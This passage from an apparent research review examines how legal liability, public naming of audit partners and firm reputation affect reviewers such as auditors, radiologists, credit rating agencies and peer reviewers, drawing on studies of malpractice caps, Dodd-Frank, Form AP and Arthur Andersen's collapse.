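Many studies of deaths probably fail the second test. The most precise estimate for deaths in Frakes and Jena's table of results had a standard error of about 3.5 per cent, so a change had to be at least about 7 per cent to be statistically significant. A study with that precision would nearly always miss the 1 per cent increase in the earlier example. Frakes and Jena's results for caps are more informative, because the confidence intervals were narrow and the study included several outcomes that depend more directly on care. These results make it unlikely that caps caused a large decline in quality across all patients.

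A null result can also occur when two real effects offset each other. Courtemanche and Garuccio found that caps increase the number of doctors in at least some circumstances, especially in specialities with a high risk of lawsuits. If patients see a doctor sooner but each doctor takes slightly less care, deaths might not change. That result would reassure a legislator considering a cap, but it would not show whether liability makes an individual more diligent.

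Another difficulty is that states adopted caps in different years, so the usual regression sometimes includes a state that already has a cap in the comparison group for a state just adopting one. If the harm from a cap builds up slowly, care in the earlier adopter is still getting worse when the later one adopts its cap. The later adopter then looks better than it should, and the estimate of harm is too small. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that few studies of malpractice reform have corrected for this, since statisticians have only recently understood the problem.

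Research since the 2020 review has not overturned its conclusion, but has slightly strengthened the case for some deterrence. Zabinski and Black's final results, published in 2022, are the most direct evidence that weaker liability increases preventable harm. Cano-Urbina and Montanera's 2023 study of births found fewer cases of newborn anaemia and better adherence to prenatal care guidelines after reforms of joint and several liability. Panthöfer (2022), however, found that doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after caps, with no detectable rise in hospital admissions for conditions that antibiotics prevent.

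Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on all the effects of tort reform and concluded that noneconomic caps do not generally make patients' outcomes worse. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in lower liability, paid for the research. They acknowledge that null results may reflect imprecise estimates. For care other than childbirth, the better-designed studies of caps include two that found fewer accidental deaths, several that found no effect, and two that found more harm. Of the two that found more harm, one measured non-fatal complications of care and the other, a 2012 study by Cotet, measured deaths from medical and surgical complications. A loss of diligence should appear first in complications, so these two studies deserve more weight than a simple count would give them.

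## Extra caution as a side effect of liability

Fear of lawsuits can lead reviewers to protect themselves by giving more warnings, ordering more tests or refusing more work, without getting any better at detecting errors.

### Why a false alarm is safer than a miss

Radiologists have more reason to fear a lawsuit for missing a tumour than for calling back a healthy patient. A missed tumour may shorten the patient's life by years, and the patient's lawyer can show the old scan to a jury. An unnecessary callback takes an afternoon and causes some lost sleep, which is rarely enough harm to justify a suit. *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine* (Miziara and Miziara, 2022) reports that American suits alleging a failure to diagnose cancer rose by 50 per cent between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

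For auditors, a false alarm has a price too, because the client may leave or even sue. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, a working paper on going-concern opinions, puts the two risks into one formula. Let p be the chance that the client fails within a year. If the auditor stays silent and the company fails, investors sue with probability λ and the auditor stands to lose W. If the auditor warns and the company survives, the auditor loses F, mainly in future fees. An auditor who cares only about money then warns whenever

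p > F / (F + λW)

Suppose that F is $100,000 and W is $10m.

| Chance of a suit after a miss (λ), invented figures | The auditor warns if the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 40% | 2% |

The auditor in the last row knows no more about any client than the auditor in the first row, but warns far more of them. The first increases in legal risk have the largest effect. Raising the risk from 1 to 5 per cent lowers the threshold by 33 percentage points, while raising it from 20 to 40 per cent lowers the threshold by about two points.

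A warning also seems to help the auditor once a suit has begun. Chang cites two American studies, by Carcello and Palmrose (1994) and Kaplan and Williams (2013), as evidence that a going-concern opinion reduces what auditors pay. This makes sense, because investors who had read a warning have little basis for claiming they weren't told. The share price has probably already dropped too, so they lose less when the company fails. Careful work gives less certain protection. Chang also cites Kadous (2000), who found that a high-quality audit isn't enough by itself to keep the auditor out of court when a client fails.

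Auditors can also protect themselves in smaller ways. Chang mentions evidence that they describe difficult judgements in more detail when a client carries more litigation risk. Such descriptions reduced blame in experiments by Owens and colleagues.

### Judges who favour investors

Federal judges hear most investors' suits. They hold office for life, and those appointed by Democratic presidents side with private plaintiffs more often. Three judges drawn at random from the regional circuit hear each appeal, so researchers measure a circuit's leaning by the chance that a panel would have a majority of Democratic appointees. In a circuit of 12 judges, that chance is 36 per cent with five Democratic appointees and 64 per cent with seven. Two retirements can therefore change an auditor's legal risk even when the auditor and its clients stay the same.

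Li, Qi and Zhang (2024), in *The impacts of federal judge ideology on auditor litigation risk*, found that auditors with clients in liberal jurisdictions were more likely to be sued and paid more when they were. These clients received more going-concern opinions and paid higher fees. The quality of their audited accounts was not detectably different, so if the higher fees paid for extra work, that work did not detectably improve the accounts.

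In contrast, Al-Hadi and colleagues found that restatements were rarer where state law exposed auditors to more claims. The difference may arise because most federal suits require proof of at least recklessness, not just negligence. An auditor who is already far from reckless gains little legal protection from a few more days of checking, but a warning still helps.

Gu, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Federal judge ideology and the going-concern reporting incentives*, found that judges' leanings affected smaller audit firms more than the Big Four. The formula can explain this if lawyers pursue rich firms even in unfriendly courts, because those firms would then already have a low threshold, which friendlier courts would barely lower further.

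The working-paper version also reports errors in 17,073 annual audits of financially distressed companies from 2001 to 2014. An 18-point rise in the chance of a Democratic majority made clients of smaller audit firms about 0.9 percentage points more likely to receive a first warning, compared with an average of 10 per cent. The effect remained when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. Smaller firms raised more false alarms under liberal judges, but they did not miss significantly fewer failures. For the Big Four, neither error rate changed significantly.

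The auditors became more cautious, but not all of that caution was necessarily defensive. Some of the added warnings may have gone to the right companies without producing a detectable fall in missed failures. Most companies that receive a warning survive the year, so almost any increase in warnings will appear as an increase in false alarms. Missed failures are the better test, but failures are rare. If liberal judges led smaller audit firms to warn 45 of every 100 failing clients instead of 40, the gain would be about the size of an ordinary chance fluctuation.

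### The clients that Arthur Andersen left behind

When Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, who took over accounts that a disgraced firm had approved. Chang, Cahan and Zhang (2006) found that former Andersen clients had lower abnormal accruals in 2002 than other clients of the largest audit firms, and that their accruals had fallen further. The usual explanation is that the new auditors saw Andersen's past work as a legal risk and insisted on cautious estimates.

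The comparison is good because every large firm faced the same public anger after Enron. But low accruals can result from correcting old errors as well as from caution. If Andersen had let a client overstate what its customers would pay, an accurate new auditor would make the client write off the excess. That would push the year's accruals below normal even if the auditor had no fear of being sued. Evidence from a single year can't distinguish such a correction from a lasting habit of understating profit.

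### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Credit rating agencies examine a company's finances and grade its bonds by the risk of default, from AAA down to D. Investors rely on these grades, and bonds rated BB+ or lower count as speculative. In 2007 and 2008, many mortgage-linked securities defaulted despite high ratings, and the US Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act.

Before the Act, agencies could defend their ratings as opinions protected by the right to free speech. Investors had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. Afterwards, investors only had to show that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The Act also made it easier for the securities regulator to punish agencies.

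Another provision made agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the official documents for a new bond issue. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, which suggests that fear of a lawsuit can lead reviewers to withhold a review altogether. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the regulator suspended the provision for those securities.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, examined 26,625 rating announcements on US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012 to find out whether the agencies had become more accurate or only harsher. They defined a false warning as a speculative rating on a bond that does not default within a year. They also analysed separately the industries where Fitch, the third large agency, had a small market share. Earlier research had found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P)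 guard their reputations most closely in those industries, because weaker competition gives them more future income to lose.

| Change after the Act | All industries | Industries with the lowest Fitch share |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative rating, other things equal | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning, other things equal | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
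| Average fall in a bond's price on a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |

Share prices also reacted less to downgrades, falling by 1.25 per cent instead of 2.46 per cent. Bond prices reacted to upgrades about as strongly as before. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that agencies were downgrading companies partly to protect themselves, and that investors had learned to give downgrades less weight.

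The evidence that false warnings increased is weaker than it looks. Before any adjustment, their share fell from 44.8 to 39.2 per cent, because companies' finances recovered after the crisis. The increase appears only when a statistical model is used to estimate how far ratings should have improved, so it depends on that model being right. Few speculative bonds default within a year, so counting false warnings is also nearly the same as counting speculative ratings. Allowing two years for a default gave similar results, but defaults are still uncommon over that period. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so there were no missed defaults for the new caution to prevent.

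The price reactions are more independent evidence, because investors judge for themselves how much a downgrade matters. However, agencies also changed ratings by fewer notches at a time after the Act, and smaller downgrades should move prices less. The earlier period also includes the panic of 2008, which may have made price reactions stronger. The panic alone is a less likely explanation, though, because the reaction to downgrades did not weaken in industries where Fitch was strong.

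Other studies reached different conclusions. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam also measured how prices responded to rating changes, and found that ratings became more informative after the Act, except for highly complex assets. deHaan (2016), in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, found almost no sign that ratings had deteriorated during or after the crisis, and some signs of improvement. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) reports that S&P's ratings of US state governments were higher and more stable after the Act, so fear of lawsuits evidently didn't make the agency harsher with every borrower.

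deHaan's result may be compatible with harsher corporate ratings. One of his measures shows how well ratings rank companies, with future defaulters at the bottom. If an agency lowers every rating by one notch, the ranking stays the same even though more sound companies end up in the speculative grades. In the terms of signal-detection theory, the threshold has moved and d′ hasn't. The disagreement over price reactions is harder to resolve, so the evidence for harsher corporate ratings is better than the evidence that they became less informative.

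Harsher ratings harm the companies that receive them. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) compared low-rated companies with similar unrated ones. After the Act, the low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less, apparently to avoid another downgrade. Neither the financial crisis nor a shortage of credit explained the difference.

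### Hospitals where some patients could not sue

The American Medical Association defines defensive medicine as tests and treatments that a doctor would not have performed without the threat of a malpractice suit. Doctors at US military hospitals did not face that threat when they treated active-duty personnel, who could not sue over negligent care. Family members could sue the same hospitals, and everyone could sue a civilian hospital.

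*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2018) used the closure of hospitals on military bases to separate the effect of this immunity from other differences between hospitals. When a base hospital closes, soldiers and their families often go to civilian hospitals instead. Soldiers treated there gain the right to sue, which their families already had. If the soldiers' care then increases more than their families' care, the difference is probably a response to legal risk.

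Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference came from diagnostic tests, according to an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. RevCycleIntelligence, a trade publication, reports that the effect was larger in states without caps on noneconomic damages. This supports the explanation that fear of lawsuits raises spending, because civilian doctors in those states risked larger damages.

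The result for tests matters most for reviewers because testing, like reviewing, is a search for something wrong. It also makes caution harder to distinguish from diligence, since a doctor who orders another scan is trying to find disease. That effort is wasted only if the scan rarely changes what happens to the patient. The military results suggest that many of the extra tests rarely did.

The findings don't prove this, and Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive. Soldiers are mostly young and fit, so few have a serious illness for a doctor to miss, and a small rise in missed diagnoses would be hard to detect. Doctors on a base also treated families who could sue. If the doctors used the same routines for everyone, the study understates how much defensive care liability produces, and perhaps how much harm complete immunity would do. Even so, 5 per cent is modest, and most of the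 care these doctors gave did not depend on the threat of a suit.

### When extra caution is worth its cost

A reviewer who becomes more cautious for selfish reasons may still do the right thing. From society's point of view, the auditor's formula needs different costs. Let A be the harm that a false alarm does to everyone affected, and M the harm from a missed failure. A warning then does more good than harm if

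p > A / (A + M)

If a missed failure is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the auditor should issue a warning whenever a company's chance of failing is at least 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Of the companies right at that threshold, 20 in 21 will survive.

The auditor in the earlier table who faced a 1 per cent chance of a suit warned only when failure was more likely than not, a threshold that was far too high. At a 20 per cent chance of a suit, the auditor's threshold matched society's, and at 40 per cent it was too low. Raising the risk of a suit therefore first corrected the auditor's leniency towards a paying client and then made the auditor too cautious. An increase in warnings after liability rises does not show whether the auditors' threshold was too high or too low.

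The same test applies to the earlier example of an auditor who warned ten more failing companies and 42 more healthy ones. The change was worthwhile if a missed failure did more than 4.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. Lenders to a bankrupt company can easily lose that much more than a healthy company loses through a mistaken warning, unless the warning cuts off the healthy company's credit.

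The more cautious reviewers already are, the less they gain from extra caution. Suppose radiologists examine 100,000 women, of whom 500 have breast cancer, and can tell the two groups apart with a d′ of 2.4. The rows differ only in how readily the radiologists call women back.

| Healthy women called back (invented figures) | Cancers found (of 500) | Extra false alarms per extra cancer found |
|---|---|---|
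| 4% | 371 | – |
| 8% | 420 | 81 |
| 12% | 445 | 159 |
| 16% | 460 | 265 |
| 20% | 470 | 398 |

If each false alarm costs $500 in tests and worry, and finding a cancer is worth $100,000, going from 8 to 12 per cent is worthwhile because each additional cancer found costs about $80,000. Going from 12 to 16 per cent isn't, because each one costs about $133,000.

A radiologist who weighs only their own costs would choose differently. If a missed cancer has an expected legal cost of $10,000 and a callback takes $5 worth of time, it is in the radiologist's interest to call back up to 2,000 healthy women to find one more cancer. This radiologist would go well past 20 per cent. Auditors, unlike the radiologist, have a reason to hold back, because they can lose a client by giving an unwelcome warning.

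Better detection would let radiologists find more cancers without calling back more healthy women. If training or more careful reading raised d′ from 2.4 to 2.8, they would find about 460 cancers while still calling back only 8 per cent of healthy women. If they only became more cautious, they would have to call back almost 8,000 more healthy women to find as many cancers.

These calculations assume that people keep responding to warnings as reviewers give more of them. Investors may not have done so after the Dodd-Frank Act, and patients might not either. If the callback rate rose from 8 to 12 per cent and one woman in ten then ignored her callback letter, doctors would treat about 400 cancers instead of 420.

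## Naming the audit partner

When a reviewer is sued over a mistake, insurers and colleagues pay most of the cost. Requiring audit firms to publish the engagement partner's name puts that partner's own reputation at risk, even if nobody sues.

Naming the audit partner could lead to more careful audits in three ways. Partners may feel more responsible for an audit if outsiders can link the result to them. Clients and investors can build a record of each partner's audits and avoid a partner whose clients repeatedly have to correct their accounts. Investors may also find it easier to sue a partner whose name they know, though this could make partners more cautious without making them better at finding errors.

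### Signing, being named and being listed

The strength of these effects is likely to depend on where the name appears.

| Format | Example | How a reader finds out who led the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's own signature | UK, for financial years ending from April 2009 | Reads the signature on the audit report |
| Name in the report | Canadian companies without a US listing | Reads the name in the audit report |
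| Separate filing | US-listed companies since 2017 | Looks up the audit in the regulator's database |
| Permit number | Quebec since December 2008 | Traces the number given in the report |

When the PCAOB raised the idea of a signature in 2009, it argued that signing itself has a psychological effect. Appearing in a database is unlikely to have that effect. A name in the audit report also reaches all its readers, while a separate filing reaches only people who look for it, perhaps weeks later.

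The formats also differ in the legal risk they create for the partner. Under the main US provision on securities fraud, some courts hold people liable only for misstatements that the public could attribute to them at the time. A partner who signs just the firm's name can argue that the statement was the firm's. Under the stricter law on share offerings, investors can sue an accountant who has agreed to be named as having certified the accounts. A name in the audit report could therefore expose the partner under both laws. A separate filing avoids exposure under the share-offering law because it isn't part of the offering documents. None of these formats makes the partner personally liable in the way that Taiwanese law does.

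### From a signature to Form AP

In 2006 the European Union required a named person to sign each audit report. An advisory committee to the US Treasury urged the PCAOB in October 2008 to consider the same rule, and the board asked for comments in July 2009. Board member Daniel Goelzer wrote in the PCAOB's *Statement on Concept Release on Requiring the Engagement Partner to Sign* that investors wanted partners to stake their own reputations on their audits, and that some compared a signature to the certifications that chief executives have had to sign since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Another statement from the PCAOB's board questioned the comparison, because executives had often claimed not to understand their company's accounts, whereas partners rarely denied responsibility for an audit.

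The audit firms opposed requiring the partner to sign the audit report. The Center for Audit Quality (2009), an industry body whose governing board included the heads of the largest US firms, argued that an audit is the work of a whole firm, because the partner relies on specialists, other offices and a second reviewer whom the partner doesn't choose. It added that partners already answer to their colleagues, to the client's audit committee (the directors who hire the auditor) and to regulators who can bar them from practice.

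The letter also warned that investors would compile "scorecards" blaming partners for bankruptcies and other troubles unrelated to the audit. Partners might then avoid risky companies. Fear of personal liability could also make them less willing to use their own judgement and lead them to demand rigid rules.

These objections are hard to reconcile. If partners already felt fully accountable, signing their names shouldn't have changed how they worked, yet the firms expected it to make partners more timid and audits more expensive. Both objections can be right only if more pressure makes partners more cautious but not more diligent. This is plausible, because smaller audit firms under liberal judges raised more false alarms without missing significantly fewer failures.

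PCAOB's *Docket 029* lists five releases between July 2009 and the final rule in December 2015. In 2011 and again in 2013, the board proposed naming the partner in the audit report instead of requiring the partner's signature. The firms still objected, largely because of the legal risk, so in June 2015 the board suggested naming the partner on a separate form. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, was disappointed and argued that the audit report is auditors' main way of communicating with investors and would give them the name sooner. Audit firms generally accepted the form, although KPMG said it would not improve audits. Steven Harris, a board member who had wanted a signature, called the form a compromise.

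*Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2016) sets out how Rule 3211 works. For every report on a listed company, the audit firm files a Form AP with the partner's name and a ten-digit number that distinguishes partners with similar names. The firm normally has 35 days after the report first appears in a filing with the SEC, the US securities regulator, but only ten days for a share offering. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the rule might still increase auditors' liability. It wanted the rule to lapse after five years unless a review found that it had helped investors and the capital markets. The SEC approved the rule without that condition, and it took effect for audit reports issued from 31 January 2017.

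### The first year of Form AP

In *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) compared the rule's first year with the year before and found that audit quality improved, fees rose and auditors issued their reports sooner. They concluded that the results supported the PCAOB's reasons for the rule. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, by Dao and colleagues, also compared different periods and found that audit quality improved.

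In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham and colleagues found much the same when they simply compared the two years. Abnormal accruals and an estimate of the risk of misstatement fell, and fees rose, but auditors more often gave an apparently wrong opinion on a company's internal controls. However, three of these four changes were not significantly different from the changes a year earlier, before the rule existed. In a before-and-after comparison, any trend already under way looks like an effect of the rule.

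The researchers therefore added comparison groups. The first was large companies that had already identified the partner at their annual shareholder meeting and kept a recording or transcript on their website. In 2016 they found 167 such companies. The second was companies whose auditors signed their reports between July 2016 and 30 January 2017, the day before the rule took effect.

Only one of the nine measures showed a significant difference against these groups. That measure captures how promptly a company's profit reflects bad news compared with good news, so the difference may indicate caution rather than better detection. With nine tests, it could also be due to chance.

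Audit fees rose by about 4 per cent relative to those at companies that had already identified their partners. They didn't rise significantly relative to those in the second group, or to those at British companies, which Cunningham and colleagues used as a further check, so it is unclear whether the rule made audits more expensive.

The two main studies agree on what happened in 2017 but disagree about how much of it to attribute to the rule. The comparison groups make Cunningham and colleagues' answer more convincing. One weakness of these groups is that a partner who signed in January 2017 knew that Form AP would soon list them for other audits, and may already have been working more carefully. That would make the rule look less effective than it was. The British comparison doesn't have this problem, because partners there had been signing since 2009, and it also showed no significant improvement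 in American audit quality.

The study could have missed a small effect. In the comparison with companies that had already identified their partners, the 95 per cent confidence interval for abnormal accruals ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. An earlier study of the British rule had estimated a fall of 0.041, so any average improvement in the United States was probably less than half as large. Abnormal accruals also appeared lower at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, but the researchers tested many such subgroups, and other measures of quality did not show the same pattern.

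Both studies had only one year of data after the rule, so neither could measure its longer-term effect. Cunningham and colleagues also could not use restatements, because a company typically takes more than two years to announce one.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

The main evidence that naming partners works is a British study, *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013), which examined the first year in which partners had to sign their own names. Abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies reported profits that just reached a target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state a reservation about the accounts, and investors could learn more from reported profits. Fees also rose significantly. The results generally held in comparisons of British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe.

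The rule's effect is hard to separate from other changes, though. It came into force during the financial crisis, when auditors had good reason to qualify more reports and managers had less scope for optimistic estimates. Companies in the comparison countries went through the crisis too, but not necessarily to the same degree. Other parts of the UK's Companies Act 2006 also came into force around the same time.

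Two later studies found that financial analysts benefited. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, concluded that British analysts had better information after the rule, partly because audits had improved. *Economic Consequences of Implementing the Engagement Partner Signature Requirement in the UK* (2016) found smaller forecast errors after the rule, both between 2008 and 2010 and between 2004 and 2014. It found the same pattern when it used a comparison group. The comparison matters because profits are unusually hard to predict in a crisis, so forecasts would probably have become more accurate anyway as the economy recovered.

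The Netherlands also made partners sign audit reports, which is why W.G. Bakker's name appears below the one on ING. Cunningham and colleagues report that Blay and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change in audit quality after the Dutch rule.

The British and American results may differ because American auditors were already under so much pressure from lawsuits and inspectors that another incentive made no difference. How partners are named could also matter, since British partners sign the report and American partners appear only in a database.

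Canada offers a test of both explanations. It regulates auditors less stringently than the United States does, and it introduced three formats for identifying the partner at different times for different groups of companies. In *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024) could therefore compare companies within one country. For Quebec's permit numbers, they used companies in the other provinces as the comparison group. For Form AP, they compared non-Quebec companies that were also listed in the United States with those that weren't. They also tested the rule that put partners' names in the audit report itself, and studied the permit numbers over a longer period.

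These four tests, each with eight measures of quality, gave 32 results. Three were significant, all showing an improvement. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce one or two. The shared direction of the three is only slight evidence that naming helps, because measures of audit quality often move together and all three may reflect a single chance difference. Bédard and colleagues concluded that naming had no widespread effect. They doubt that the format or the short time span of earlier studies explains why those studies disagreed.

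The Canadian study deserves more weight than the British one because its comparison groups shared the same economy and largely the same regulation, and because its measures included restatements. Apart from the permit numbers, however, it provides little evidence about what happens once investors have had many years to build up a record of each partner. It also didn't test a personal signature, the format the PCAOB originally expected to work best.

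### What a partner's name tells investors

A public record can put pressure on partners only if investors or clients learn something useful from their names. Some research since 2017 suggests that they do. *Audit partner style and financial statement comparability* (Frost, He and colleagues, 2024) used Form AP data to compare pairs of companies in the same industry and year. The difference between two companies' abnormal accruals was 12.6 per cent smaller than average when the same Big Four partner had audited both, but only 4.4 per cent smaller when they shared an audit office but not a partner.

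A partner's judgement seems to affect the accounts in ways that readers can't tell from the firm's name. But two companies' accounts can be similar because the same partner was equally lenient with both. Frost and colleagues measured whether partners differ, but didn't test whether naming them made anyone more careful.

*Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning* (Bhat, Desai and colleagues, 2022) found weaker evidence in American banking. US banks have had to name their audit partners to the Federal Reserve, the central bank, since 2005, but the names aren't public. Individual partners appeared to affect how much a bank set aside for bad loans, but not in the years after the financial crisis. The researchers suggest that partners' own judgement matters most when the economy is very uncertain.

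Details about the partner may not help investors much. Burke and colleagues found no association between audit quality and partners' gender, education, workload or social connections. A partner's past failures are probably more informative. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by Lambert and colleagues in which investors were less willing to buy shares in a company if its audit partner had another client with a restatement. In real markets, however, another early study found no significant change in share trading around the days when audit firms filed Form AP, even if the company had a new partner.

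Investors may need years of data before Form AP filings are useful to them. Until then, the main users of a partner's record are audit committees, which knew their partner's name before the form was introduced but couldn't easily look up the partner's other clients.

### How an audit firm may respond when clients can identify its partners

Lee and Levine (2020), in *Audit partner identification and audit quality*, modelled a firm in which each partner chooses how carefully to work and the partnership chooses how much internal quality control to have. In their model, Form AP makes clients more likely to see a partner's past performance, which gives each partner more reason to do good audits for a given level of quality control. But the partnership may then have less reason to maintain its controls, and audits can get worse overall.

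Suppose partners overlook 20 per cent of serious errors and the firm's internal review catches half of those, so 10 per cent get through. If naming partners leads them to overlook only 15 per cent, and the review still catches half, then 7.5 per cent get through. But if the firm also cuts back its review until it catches only 30 per cent of what partners miss, 10.5 per cent get through, slightly more than before partners were named.

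Naming the audit partner might lead a firm to cut back on quality control, because a partner with a public record depends less on the firm's collective reputation and so gains less from paying to check colleagues' work. Limited liability partnerships could weaken mutual monitoring in a similar way. Lee and Levine found that whether disclosure improves audits depends critically on the level of outside oversight. For example, inspectors who examine a firm's quality control could limit how far it declines.

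According to Cunningham and colleagues, another model, by Carcello and Santore (2015), predicts that partners will gather more evidence and report more conservatively than is ideal once the public knows who they are. Naming partners would then increase their diligence, but by more than is worthwhile.

### Signed reviews at medical journals

Medical journals have randomly assigned peer reviewers, the scientists who check a paper before publication, to be named or anonymous. Researchers can't easily do the same with audit partners. Peer reviewers aren't normally sued over their reviews, so these trials come close to measuring the effect of naming by itself.

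In a 1999 trial by van Rooyen and colleagues, the *British Medical Journal* chose two reviewers for each of 125 papers and randomly selected one of them to have their name revealed to the authors. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on scientific publishing, describes a trial by van Rooyen that found no significant difference in quality between signed and anonymous reviews. In a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, however, signed reviews scored 5.5 per cent higher, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. About a quarter of the reviewers that journal approached refused to sign.

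*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined seven randomised comparisons of this kind. Naming reviewers improved the quality of their reports by 0.14 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, the average signed report would be better than about 56 per cent of anonymous ones. Named reviewers didn't spend significantly more time on their reports. One trial may have diluted the result because all its reviewers gave their names. It compared signed reviews that the journal published with signed reviews shown only to the authors and other reviewers.

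The quality scores are an imperfect measure of diligence. They are based on criteria such as whether a review discusses the paper's methods and makes constructive comments, and a reviewer can score well on these while missing a serious error.

Named reviewers were also less likely to recommend rejecting a paper. Their odds of doing so were 44 per cent lower, so if anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of all papers, named ones would recommend rejecting about 36 per cent. Some of the rejections they avoided may have been unfair, but they may also have wanted to avoid offending authors who could later review the reviewers' work.

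The firms expected the opposite, that audit partners would become more cautious if they were named. The difference may depend on who learns the name. In most of the trials, authors learned the reviewer's name, and they wanted a favourable verdict. An audit client already knows its partner, so Form AP mainly gives the name to investors, who lose money when an auditor misses a failure.

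## What happened to audit firms that lost their reputation

Investors mostly know an audit by the name of the firm, even where the law requires firms to name the audit partner. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) sets out the usual theory of why a firm's reputation should keep its auditors careful. A company can check its own accounts, so it hires an outside auditor mainly for a verdict that investors will believe. A firm known for sloppy work can't provide one, so no single client should be worth the damage that a bad audit could do to the firm's reputation.

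### Reputation and the ability to pay

Investors may also value a large audit firm as insurance, because it can pay more damages than a small one, even if it audits no better.

A fall in a company's share price can't show whether investors expect to recover less money from its auditor or trust the audit less. Suppose they see a 5 per cent chance that the company's accounts hide a loss of $100m, and expect to recover $20m of it from the auditor. Their expected loss is 5% × $80m = $4m. If the auditor becomes too poor to pay, this rises to 5% × $100m = $5m, and the company should lose $1m of its market value even though nobody thinks any worse of the audit. If the auditor can still pay but investors trust its work less, they might raise the chance of a hidden loss to 6.25 per cent. Their expected loss is then also 6.25% × $80m = $5m.

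In the United States, the audit firms with the best reputations also have the most money to lose in court, and a scandal damages both. Japan offers a cleaner test. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, describe auditors' legal liability there in the mid-2000s as essentially non-existent, except for the few Japanese companies with shares listed in America. Investors had almost no insurance to lose, so if companies left a disgraced auditor, they had some other reason. (If lawsuits were this rare, it is also harder to credit liability for the extra accountants that Japanese firms put on their audits after becoming limited liability partnerships.)

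### The end of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US-listed companies. Its reputation was already damaged. The SEC had fined it $7m over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, and it had agreed to pay $110m to settle lawsuits over another client, Sunbeam.

Enron acknowledged an SEC inquiry on 22 October 2001 and filed for bankruptcy that December. On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. Prosecutors indicted the firm on 14 March, and a jury found it guilty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction on 31 May 2005 because the trial judge had not told the jury that the crime required people to know they were doing wrong. The decision came too late to save Andersen's audit business. The charge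 concerned the shredding, so no court in that case ruled on whether Andersen had audited badly.

The best-known estimate of what Andersen's disgrace cost its clients comes from Chaney and Philipich. According to Vanderbilt University's press release *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies’ market value* (2002), shares in the 284 clients they examined fell by 2 per cent in the three days after Andersen admitted shredding documents. Shares in companies audited by its Houston office, which had handled Enron, fell by 4 per cent. The average loss was $37.1m per client, or more than $10bn altogether.

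Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, blamed most of this on a sharp drop in the oil price on the same days. Andersen had more clients in industries that such a drop hurts, particularly in Houston. Once they allowed for this, they found little sign that Andersen's reputation had mattered, and they found little support for it in two other Enron-related events. Figures in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) fit their explanation. Oil refining and extraction made up 3.9 per cent of Andersen's large clients from 1998 to 2000, compared with 1.8 per cent at the other four big firms. Utilities made up 20.5 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent.

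Share prices of Andersen's clients fell again around its indictment (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006, *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*). But by then investors had several reasons to sell. Andersen might soon have no money to pay damages, and every client faced the trouble and expense of finding another auditor.

The timing of the departures also fits poorly with the reputation theory. Skinner and Srinivasan cite Barton (2005), who found that 95 per cent of the clients that switched did so after the indictment. Few left because of Enron or the shredding alone. Most waited until the firm seemed likely to close, when even clients happy with its audits had to find another auditor.

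### Whether Andersen's audits had been worse

If reputation rewards good work, Andersen, which collapsed, should have been a worse auditor than the large firms that survived. Eisenberg and Macey checked this using restatements at about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001. After allowing for the client's size, region and industry, they found no significant difference in restatements between Andersen's clients and those of the other large firms.

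Dyck and colleagues repeated the comparison using eight measures of fraud and misreporting for 1998 to 2000. About 16 per cent of Andersen's clients restated accounts from those years, compared with 14 per cent of the other big firms' clients. The SEC took accounting enforcement action against 3.5 per cent of Andersen's clients and 4.6 per cent of the other firms' clients. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no other measure showed Andersen's clients to be more fraudulent.

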